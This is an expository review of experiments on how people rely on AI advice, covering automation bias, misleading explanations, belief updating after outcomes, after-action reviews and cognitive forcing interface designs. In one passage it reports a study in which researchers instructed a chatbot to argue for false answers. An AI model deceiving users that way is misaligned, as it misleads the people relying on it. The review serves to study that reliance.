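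These people showed no sign of deliberating more. They spent no longer on the AI's recommendations, and more time might not have helped. Across the experiment, an extra ten seconds on the first choice was associated with accuracy about two points lower, even after allowing for how blurred the image was. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the slowest decisions were also the least accurate. However, of the 110 people expecting a review, 42 said they felt uncomfortable about the decision, compared with 27 in the other group. Fewer also strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38 compared with 55), so some apparently knew they were passing up good advice.

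A larger study of paid workers found much the same thing. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images, with the chance of a second job at double the pay if an evaluator rated them highly. When the evaluator could see how often they had switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Like Anna, they rejected more recommendations without becoming more selective about which to accept.

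Almog had told the workers that the evaluator would consider only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. Their worry still had some basis, because when Almog later had workers rate each other, with pay that depended only on accuracy, the raters penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

### Explanations that work as intended and still mislead

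Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that an explanation can mislead people who take it in exactly as its designers intended. Someone who learns that high mileage lowered a car's estimated price understands the estimate better and might therefore spot a mistake in it, but might also conclude that the system knows about cars and is responsible for the answer. When explanations fail to improve decisions, researchers often conclude instead that people couldn't understand them or didn't bother to read them.

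In an experiment published in *Decision Support Systems* in 2026, Matschak and colleagues asked 200 people to judge, with help from an AI, whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback on their performance. On average, people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help 0.6 times, so they would have done slightly better without it.

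People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how this rating was related to harmful switches, meaning switches from a right answer to a wrong one. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these went with more harmful switches. On the study's scale, the two effects add up to

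$$-0.255 + 0.428 = 0.173$$

so the net relationship was a small increase.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Matschak and colleagues randomised only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, and someone who had gone along with the AI might well have then rated it as competent. Whether people saw an explanation correlated only weakly with their number of harmful switches (0.105), which could easily be chance in a group of 200.

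Matschak and colleagues stress that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. But the overall relationship between transparency and helpful switches was 0.174, almost the same as for harmful ones. That looks more like a general tendency to accept the AI's answers than a particular tendency to accept its mistakes. The study also didn't measure how people processed the explanations, so it can't show that the people who were misled had read them carefully.

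The proposed mechanism is still plausible, because an account of how a system reached its answer doesn't show that the answer is right. If the system has the wrong mileage for a car, its explanation can still accurately describe how it used that mileage. A careful reader won't find the error unless they can also check the car or its papers.

### Something to check against

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. One group saw only this, another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third also saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty. Everyone could check the verdict against two documents the AI had based it on, and then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

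Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.0 with a slight lean towards acceptance. The type of explanation did not clearly affect how often they used the verdicts. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time. Participants without a written explanation opened the documents most.

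Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to judge the AI's verdicts. Their results are consistent with this, but everyone in the study had the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. The choice was also easier than a real one, because participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any. A working fact-checker who sent back 27% of the correct verdicts would have to do that research.

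People also need to know how to judge the evidence. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the documents' sources. Some participants went back to the evidence but relied on a superficial cue, treating the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

When people lack both relevant knowledge and anything to check against, greater motivation does little to protect them from bad advice. In one of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues on film details, AI advice lowered accuracy about as much when money was at stake as when it wasn't. The advice raised people's confidence by about ten points less when they could win or lose money. They were more cautious, but they still didn't know the details they were asked about, such as the colour a football team wore.

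When people don't know the answer themselves, it is sometimes sensible to accept more of an AI's advice. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people trying to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time, about chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They could have done much better by following the AI more often.

Being good at a task doesn't seem to be enough to judge AI advice well, either. Berger and colleagues grouped people by their accuracy without AI into high, middle and low performers. The high performers also made more accurate decisions with AI, but they were not systematically better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Judging advice may depend on knowing where a particular machine tends to go wrong, which people can't learn from the subject alone.

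### Who reflects

Shaw and Nave measured three traits in their puzzle experiments: trust in AI, need for cognition, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. The table gives odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation difference in each trait. A ratio of 2 means the odds double, and a ratio below 1 means they fall. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

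| | Following a wrong answer (study 1) | Following any answer (study 2) | Following a wrong answer instead of correcting it (all studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.47 | 2.51 | 4.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.74* | 0.84* | 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | 1.09* | 0.37 |

These are correlations, and only the result for trust is consistent across all three columns. But people rated their trust after the puzzles, so trust may have led them to follow the chatbot, or following it may have increased their trust, or both. In a related result, Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted their AI more reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29).

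Fluid intelligence strongly predicted resistance to wrong answers in the first study but made no difference in the second, which used a different measure. The second study counted the chatbot's right and wrong answers together, so a person who followed more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones could get an average score. A good reasoner is also more likely to know the answer to a puzzle already. The last column counts a correction only if the person got the puzzle right, so it partly measures puzzle-solving ability rather than a habit of reflecting.

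In the first study, people who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chatbot less often and did better on the puzzles where it was wrong. But once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. Much of their advantage may have come from working the puzzles out themselves. The same trait may limit who benefits from designs that force people to think.

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, looked at styles of decision-making instead. They asked 810 volunteers to sort ten statements about food into facts and myths, with the option of seeing ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. A questionnaire measured the volunteers' decision-making styles, including *vigilance*, the habit of gathering information thoroughly before deciding, and *buckpassing*, the tendency to leave decisions to others. People high in buckpassing looked at 33% of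 the verdicts, compared with 25% for people low in it, and said they relied on the AI more. They also spent less time on its explanations, while vigilant people spent more.

These differences were small. Each extra point on the 12-point vigilance scale was associated with spending about half a second longer on an explanation, compared with an average of 14 seconds. The link between buckpassing and looking at verdicts was only borderline after Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and views of AI. Vigilant people were no less likely than others to consult the AI, and said they relied on it about as much. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as below average spent about four seconds longer on the explanations than those who rated it above average. Long reading times can therefore also reflect a lack of knowledge.

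Decision-making style made no significant difference to accuracy. People high in buckpassing got 68% of the statements right and people low in it got 71%. This is hard to reconcile with Shaw and Nave's results, where the people most inclined to think did better when the AI was wrong. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. The bat-and-ball puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so someone who thinks harder can find the answer. Mei and colleagues' participants needed facts they could not work out by reasoning, such as how many portions of dairy nutritionists recommend per day, and the only source they could consult was the AI they were judging.

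## Looking back after the decision

Reflection after acting, which Schön called reflection-on-action, can draw on the outcome, while reflection beforehand can't. A nurse who looks up a patient's test results the day after a sepsis alert can compare them with her decision. She can then revise the rule she followed, "the system is usually right", before the next alert.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) treats this revision as a regular stage of working with an AI. On each problem, people decide alone, reconsider after seeing the AI's advice, and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 and start the next problem with that level of trust.

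### How far an outcome should move a belief

One outcome seldom justifies a large change. Suppose the nurse believes that 80% of alerts are real, and holds this belief about as firmly as if it rested on ten past cases. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula from probability theory as their benchmark for revising such a belief:

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

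Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the starting belief, *S* is the number of cases it is worth, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of right and wrong outputs seen since. After one false alert, the nurse's belief should fall from 80% to 8/11, or 73%. If that alert is real instead, her belief should rise to 9/11, or 82%. Four false alerts in a row would lower it to 57%. If her starting belief had been worth 100 cases, a single false alert would lower it by less than one point.

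Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on 30 problems involving grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each problem, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they did not change their estimate. On average, they changed their estimates by about half as much as the formula implies, but when they made a change, it was about 95% as large as the formula implies. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

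Some of this may be a failure to learn, but when people expect an AI to be right and it is, the formula gives only a very small change in belief. In the nurse's case the change is less than two points, which she would never report if she rounded to the nearest five. Biswas and colleagues warn that they can't tell rounding from a belief that didn't change.

Outcomes change what people do next, at least when people see them straight away. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students discussed five questions with a chatbot and saw the correct answer after each one. On the last question, the chatbot always disagreed with them. The share of students who adopted its answer was 95% if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on two, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. Each student felt unsure about the last question, so about 40% would have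 switched by chance.

By the formula above, someone who started with the nurse's belief would still give a chatbot that had just been wrong four times a 57% chance of being right, which is close to the confidence these students had in their own answers. Following it may therefore be less foolish than it looks. The students had noticed the chatbot's errors. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how often it said things that were wrong, they gave the chatbot that was always wrong 5.6 and the one that was always right 3.0.

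Participants were much worse at working out why the chatbot was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9), although the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for false answers. The reason matters to anyone revising a rule, because a system that makes honest mistakes on hard questions may deserve trust on easy ones, which isn't true of a system that somebody has set up to mislead.

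### The after-action review

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what to do differently, and the group finishes with a plan. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adds that members of a military team first review the mission alone, and that reviewers typically trace each error to perception, decision-making or execution. On the ward, the nurse might have misread the alert, misjudged the patient despite reading the alert correctly, or rung the wrong doctor after getting both right. These errors need different remedies, and only the second error has much to do with trusting the software.

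Hospitals, fire services and transport companies have adopted after-action review. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. They adapted the review so that one person could use it to judge an AI agent, a program that makes a series of decisions by itself. The right-hand column of the table applies their steps to a sepsis alert.

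| Step | In Dodge and colleagues' first study | For a nurse reviewing an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | Learn how the task and the review work | Agree which alerts to review |
| 2. Explain the objectives | Learn what the AI is trying to achieve | Recall what the software should detect |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | Say what should happen next | Note, before any results, whether the patient seems infected |
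| 4. Identify what happened | Watch the AI act and describe it | Look up the test results |
| 5. Examine why | Suggest reasons, then see the AI's explanation | Find out which readings set off the alert |
| 6. Learn from this decision | Say whether to let the AI make such decisions, and what to change | Decide how far to trust alerts of this kind |
| 7. Learn from all of them | Answer a closing questionnaire | Look for patterns across alerts |

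Steps 3 to 6 form a loop that the reviewer repeats for each decision.

In that first study, 11 students reviewed an AI playing a game built on StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The students knew strategy games but had not studied AI. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, and only one said the review hadn't helped. But several became sure they had understood the AI's long-term plan. The explanation they saw can't have included such a plan, because the AI looked only two steps ahead.

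The second study, with 22 students, compared two kinds of explanation. One gave only the value the AI assigned to each possible move, while the other also showed what the AI predicted would happen afterwards. Students who saw the predictions could check them against the game, and one noted that a prediction about marines had been wrong. Dodge and colleagues counted 48 remarks that drew on this fuller explanation and 20 that drew on the simpler one. Everyone in both studies did the review, so neither study could show whether the review itself helped.

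In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran the missing comparison between structured and unstructured searches for errors. They recruited 65 people who played strategy games and had no training in AI, and asked them to find problems in the reasoning of an AI that was about to lose. Everyone saw the same AI explanations from two points in the game, which contained ten errors in total. Thirty-three randomly chosen people worked through the explanations row by row, saying what was wrong, why it had happened and what they would change, and could label each problem. The other 32 searched however they liked.

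| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

A larger share of the reviewers' complaints were correct, so they hadn't simply become readier to complain. Khanna and colleagues write that reviewers were almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of errors found was about three times as high. Reviewers also spent more time on the task, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the questions, the labels, the row-by-row order and the extra time. Even with all of these, they missed more than three-quarters of the errors in a two-hour session.

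Finding errors is also only part of knowing when to rely on a system. Khanna and colleagues told everyone in advance that the AI would lose, and someone who reviews only failures can't learn how often a system succeeds. In the first study, Dodge and colleagues asked reviewers whether they would let the AI make such decisions for them, which is the question closest to reliance. The two later studies kept only the question about what to change.

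Later work has mostly extended the tools. Because a long game contains dozens of decisions, *Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, adds a timeline of the whole game to help the reviewer choose which ones to examine. The paper illustrates the timeline with an imaginary user rather than testing it on real ones. In the example, the user traces a defeat to a purchase that left one side undefended. Gu and colleagues built a tool for reviewing a session in which a person and an AI build a house together in Minecraft. The person can replay the session from either participant's viewpoint and ask GPT-4 about what the AI did. This makes reviewing easier, but GPT-4's answers are themselves automated outputs. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language model explained a robot's activity logs clearly but not always accurately.

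### When experience teaches the right lesson

Most people never formally review their decisions. They learn when to trust a system by using it, and how reliable that sense is depends on what their experience could teach them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when experience can teach people to judge well. The two researchers mostly agreed, though they had expected not to, because Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong and Klein had spent his studying fire commanders and other experts whose intuition works.

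They name two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must have a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker meets the first condition because good bets pay off more often than bad ones, even though any single bet can lose.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care have reliable cues and the chance to learn them. Klein's colleagues studied some who could spot a dangerous infection in a newborn before blood tests came back positive. A stock trader has no such cues to learn, because share prices already reflect any public information that could help predict them. The trader may still feel as sure as the nurse. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. He still felt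 certain after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

An automated output can fall at either end of this range. Suppose software tells a bakery to make 200 loaves for tomorrow. If 60 are left at closing time, the manager knows the same day that the forecast was too high. Customers have fairly regular habits, so after a few months the manager may recognise the days when the software overestimates, such as wet Mondays. Underestimates are harder to learn from, because when the bread sells out by noon, the manager knows that the forecast was too low but not by how much.

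With a refused loan, the error may never show at all. Suppose that software assesses 1,000 applicants and recommends lending to 800 and refusing 200. Of the 800 borrowers, 40 default. Of the 200 people refused, 150 would have repaid. A loan officer who follows every recommendation sees 760 of 800 loans repaid, so the software looks 95% accurate. In fact it was right about

$$760 + 50 = 810$$

of the 1,000 applicants, or 81%. The 150 wrong refusals leave no trace in the officer's experience, however honestly the officer looks back. To learn about them, the bank would have to lend to some of the people the software rejects. If it picked 20 of them at random, about 15 would repay. If the officers picked the 20, they would probably choose the safest-looking ones, and the bank would learn little about the rest.

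Sometimes feedback arrives but is misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term *wicked environment* for this, along with the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he was predicting. Similarly, if a refused applicant has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate and then defaults, the software would seem to have been right, even though the higher rate may have caused the default. On the ward, a patient who gets antibiotics after an alert and stays well might have had an infection that the drugs cured, or no infection.

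Kahneman and Klein use loan approval as an example of a decision that software should take over from people. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, so a formula that weighs those signs consistently will predict defaults better than an officer who doesn't. Kahneman and Klein also say that people must keep monitoring the software, and admit that this is difficult because people grow less watchful once it makes the decisions. Refused loans add another difficulty, because even a watchful officer can't see whether those applicants would have repaid.

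In *Heuristics and Out-of-the-Loop Decision Making*, Bremhorst, Jordan and colleagues (2025) propose that experts interpret new kinds of automated output through a frame of reference, a summary of past experience that supports quick judgements. Their case study compares how experts interpreted information about decisions from a classic decision support system and from a generative AI chatbot. They conclude that their theory holds for both, but they used the same case study to develop the theory and to validate it. Two cases also can't establish whether experience made the experts' interpretations more accurate. On Kahneman and Klein's account, it would do so only where the experts had been able to learn how the machine goes wrong. Long experience with a system that fails in familiar ways might therefore be poor preparation for interpreting a chatbot's output.

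### How people misremember their own judgement

Even with clear feedback, people have to compare the outcome with their earlier judgement, and knowing the outcome distorts their memory of that judgement. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a little-known historical conflict and estimated how likely each possible ending had been. When Fischhoff told them how it had ended, they rated that ending as more likely, even if he asked them to answer as though they didn't know. A nurse who learns that an alert was false may likewise feel that she suspected it all along, and so overestimate her ability to spot false alerts.

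*Outcome bias* affects how people rate a decision rather than how they remember the odds. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to people and varied only the patient's outcome. People rated the same decision more highly when it had ended well. But ringing the doctor can be right even when the patient turns out to be fine, because a missed case of sepsis does far more harm than a needless call. A ward that criticised nurses after each false alarm would teach them to make worse decisions.

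Outcomes still matter, because over many cases they show how often the software is right. But a single outcome isn't enough to judge whether a decision was good. The third step of the after-action review offers some protection against hindsight, because a prediction that the nurse wrote down beforehand can't change to fit the result.

People reviewing a decision also try to explain why they made it, and they may make up an answer without knowing it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and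 Wilson argued that people in this situation offer a reason that would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice, rather than looking inward and finding the cause.

In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

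People can explain choices they never made, so their explanations for accepting an alert may also be wrong. A nurse who says the next day that she accepted one because of the patient's heart rate may be right, or she may have clicked "accept" out of habit and be naming the reading a careful nurse would have checked. Her account is weak evidence either way, as are surveys that ask workers how often they check an AI's output. Even skilled people can have trouble explaining their decisions. The neonatal nurses whose judgement Kahneman and Klein admire couldn't at first say how they recognised an infection. Researchers had to take the nurses through particular cases in detail to find the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

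People may know more about how hard they thought than about what swayed them. In *Feasibility of self-reflection as a tool to balance clinical reasoning strategies*, Sibbald and de Bruin (2012) asked six medical residents to interpret eight heart tracings each and to say whether they had mainly recognised a pattern or worked through it analytically. Their answers agreed fairly well with the ratings of two experts (a correlation of 0.69), but the experts based their ratings on the residents' later spoken accounts of their reasoning, so the two measures weren't fully independent. Response times provide better support, since residents had taken 40% longer over tracings they reported analysing.

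Knowing their own strategy didn't help residents much. In a second experiment, 24 residents interpreted tracings again, with instructions to use either the strategy they had reported or the opposite one. Switching strategies did not improve their scores any more than keeping the same one. Instructions to be analytical improved their scores whichever strategy they had started with.

### Whether reviewing improves later reliance

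There is good evidence that people get better at judging when to rely on automated outputs if they learn whether those outputs were right. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues favoured a chatbot with a good record over one with a bad record only if they learned the correct answers. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode more wrong answers when they got both feedback and pay.

But getting feedback doesn't necessarily make people reflect. Jones and colleagues showed people the right answer without asking them to go back over why they had believed the chatbot. Some students may have done so anyway, and others may have learned to distrust it with hardly any thought. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested a feature meant to make people reflect by having them give feedback on the AI's outputs. The feature improved neither their accuracy nor their ability to tell when to rely on the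 AI. Khanna and colleagues showed that a structured review helps people find an AI's errors, but they didn't test whether those people then followed the AI more wisely.

So none of these experiments shows that reviewing past decisions improves later reliance. A direct test would show everyone the same outcomes and have a random half use them to review their decisions. The other half would need to spend as long on the same cases without the review, because Khanna and colleagues' reviewers took more time as well as asking better questions. Both groups would then work through new cases with the same AI, and the researchers would count how many right and wrong outputs each group followed.

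## Designs that make people think before they accept

By the time people reflect on a decision they have made, it is usually too late to change it, so most designers try to make them reflect before they act. Because telling people to be careful does little to prevent automation bias, designers change the interface instead, an approach researchers call *cognitive forcing*. The interface may hold back the machine's answer, ask for the person's own answer first, or require the person to respond to a question before accepting the output.

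### From checklists to software

The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists already interrupted people's routines. In 2003, the physician Pat Croskerry described cognitive forcing strategies for doctors. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often have the knowledge they need but put it together badly, so teaching them more medicine wouldn't help. A hospital can teach them about common biases in advance, or it can interrupt them when they are about to decide by requiring a checklist, a pause called a diagnostic time-out, or a reason for ruling out an alternative. For example, a doctor about to diagnose a pulled chest muscle and send the patient home would first have to say why it isn't a heart attack.

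Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this method to AI advice. They cite medical studies in which interrupting doctors improved diagnosis more than teaching them about biases did. But the medical evidence is mixed. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) report a randomised trial in which the forcing tool did not reduce doctors' errors on cases written to provoke biased thinking.

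### A button, a first answer and a wait

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were correct for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants who compared the list with the photograph could see that, for example, rice was missing from the list.

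Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation straight away. One also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low. The three forcing designs gave the same advice later. In the *on demand* design, the person got the advice only after clicking a button. In the *update* design, they made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their mind. In the *wait* design, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image. The AI didn't need this time, but the researchers hoped people would use it to form their own view.

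The analysis covers 199 people, who each tried two designs, with 12 scored meals per design. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the two rows above it and the AI's 75% accuracy.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
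| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Designs that forced people to think before accepting the AI's answer reduced overreliance by 16 points and more than tripled the share of right choices on meals where the AI was wrong. People using these designs still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the last row suggests why. People gained about 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, and lost about 5 on the three-quarters where it was right. In the terms of signal detection, they became a little better at telling good advice from bad (*d*′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5), but also readier to reject advice in general. If *p* is the share of cases where the AI is right, forcing improves accuracy only when

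$$19\,(1-p) > 5\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.79$$

if people go on behaving in the same way. An AI that was right 90% of the time would therefore have left them slightly worse off with forcing than without it. These figures depend on small differences between rounded averages, so the threshold could easily be some way off.

### Who liked it, and who gained

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is limited. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. However, they found the task no more difficult with the forcing designs, and the slightly lower ratings for trust and preference could be due to chance. The three forcing designs also did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment does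 not show which is most effective.

The claimed trade-off rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system less made better choices. But this would also happen if people who trust an AI tend to follow its mistakes, whichever design they use.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped everyone equally. They split participants at the middle score on a four-item need for cognition questionnaire.

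| | High need for cognition: shown at once | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: shown at once | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

They conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already enjoy thinking (the high group), and so might widen the gap between them and people who enjoy it less (the low group). Overreliance fell by a statistically significant amount only in the high group. But a result that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ, and both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). Results on the full task, in which participants also had to find the best replacement, support the claim better. On meals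 where the AI was wrong, the high group's success rate on this task rose from 2% to 11% and the low group's from 3% to 6%.

People who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that forcing might be easier to introduce in high-stakes professions because the people who work in them tend to like reasoning. But those people might resent forcing even if they benefit from it.

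### Answering first

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's follows from the three-stage model, since they can notice a conflict only if they have something to compare the output with. Hussein Keke and colleagues tested this on 130 people using the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a prize behind it. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant a switch. Switching wins two times out of three, because the first pick is wrong two times out of three and the prize must then be behind the remaining door, but most people think switching makes no difference.

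Participants chose from five possible answers to each puzzle. One group had no AI. A second group could click on ready-made questions to ChatGPT and read its replies while they worked. The third group was first invited to answer each puzzle without ChatGPT, then saw the same puzzle again with ChatGPT available. They could skip the first step, but this happened only once.

| | No AI (50 people) | AI on demand (41) | Answer first, then AI (39) |
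|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | – | – | 38.5% |
| Final answers correct | 33.0% | 48.8% | 66.7% |
| Questions put to ChatGPT, per person | – | 0.63 | 1.33 |

The people who answered first did 18 points better than those with AI on demand, though with groups this small the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 points. They also asked ChatGPT twice as many questions. The on-demand group asked only 26 questions in total, so at least 15 of its 41 members asked none.

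ChatGPT's replies were always right, so the experiment shows that people who answer first make better use of good advice, but it can't show whether they detect errors better. The extra questions could do harm if the AI were less reliable. People who asked a chatbot like Shaw and Nave's twice as often would have seen twice as many tempting wrong answers.

The answer-first group also had two attempts at each puzzle. Some people may have corrected themselves because they had longer to think, or because they took the puzzle's reappearance as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A group that answered twice without AI would have shown how much of the 28-point improvement between attempts came from ChatGPT.

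The exclusions may also have exaggerated the benefit of having AI. Keke and colleagues recruited 150 people and dropped three who failed an attention check and 17 whose accounts didn't match their behaviour, such as people who said they had used ChatGPT but hadn't clicked on anything. If the three groups started with 50 people each, all 20 exclusions came from the two groups with AI. Those groups might then have lost their least attentive members while the control group kept its own. This matters less for the comparison between the two AI groups, which would have lost similar numbers.

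Buçinca and colleagues' update design did include wrong advice. There, answering first was not reliably better or worse than clicking a button or waiting.

### When a first answer sticks

A person who has committed to an answer may also defend it. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgement of a patient. This is partly reasonable, since agreement is often a sign that both are right. But a psychologist who has misjudged a patient will be inclined to dismiss a recommendation that could have corrected the mistake.

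Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person working alone is right on 60, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 48 questions, only the AI on 32, and only the person on 12. If the person answers first and then switches to the AI's answer on a share *s* of the 32 and a share *t* of the 12, the number of correct decisions is

$$48 + 32\,s + 12\,(1-t)$$

Following the AI every time would give 80 right answers. If the person wrongly gives up 20% of their own right answers, they need to accept 70% of the AI's corrections to match that. Berger and colleagues found that people accepted 34% of corrections and wrongly gave up 20% of their right answers. At those rates, the person would get about 68 questions right, which is better than working alone but 12 fewer than accepting everything.

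Showing the AI's answer first carries the opposite risk, that people will stay too close to it. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the advice. The better order probably depends on how accurate the person and the machine are. In the example above, a person who was right 90% of the time would lose much less by sticking to a first answer.

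### Holding back part of an explanation

A milder form of forcing shows the AI's answer at once but leaves out part of the reasoning, so the person has to fill it in. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) compared suggestions with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. In the first study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts.

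Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the missing part had made people think harder in a useful way, partial explanations would probably have worked better than full ones. Full explanations may have been easier to check, like the highlighted maze routes in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. People given partial explanations would then have spent effort working out information that the screen could have shown them.

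De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that people in this work engaged with the forcing when they felt capable of solving the task themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This is a sensible use of effort, but forcing may therefore have the least effect on problems where people are least able to notice a mistake.

### Questions about the decision

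A question can direct a person's effort to a particular weak point. Fischer and colleagues (2025) discuss an experiment in which people judged the logic of an explanation better when it was phrased as a question. They read a question about whether a headache means that a patient has flu, instead of a statement that the patient has flu because of a headache. To help designers write such questions more systematically, Fischer and colleagues combined a classification of Socratic questions from education with a list of what users of AI systems want to know. The resulting taxonomy covers ten aspects of a decision, including the relevance of a piece of data and the assumptions of the person deciding.

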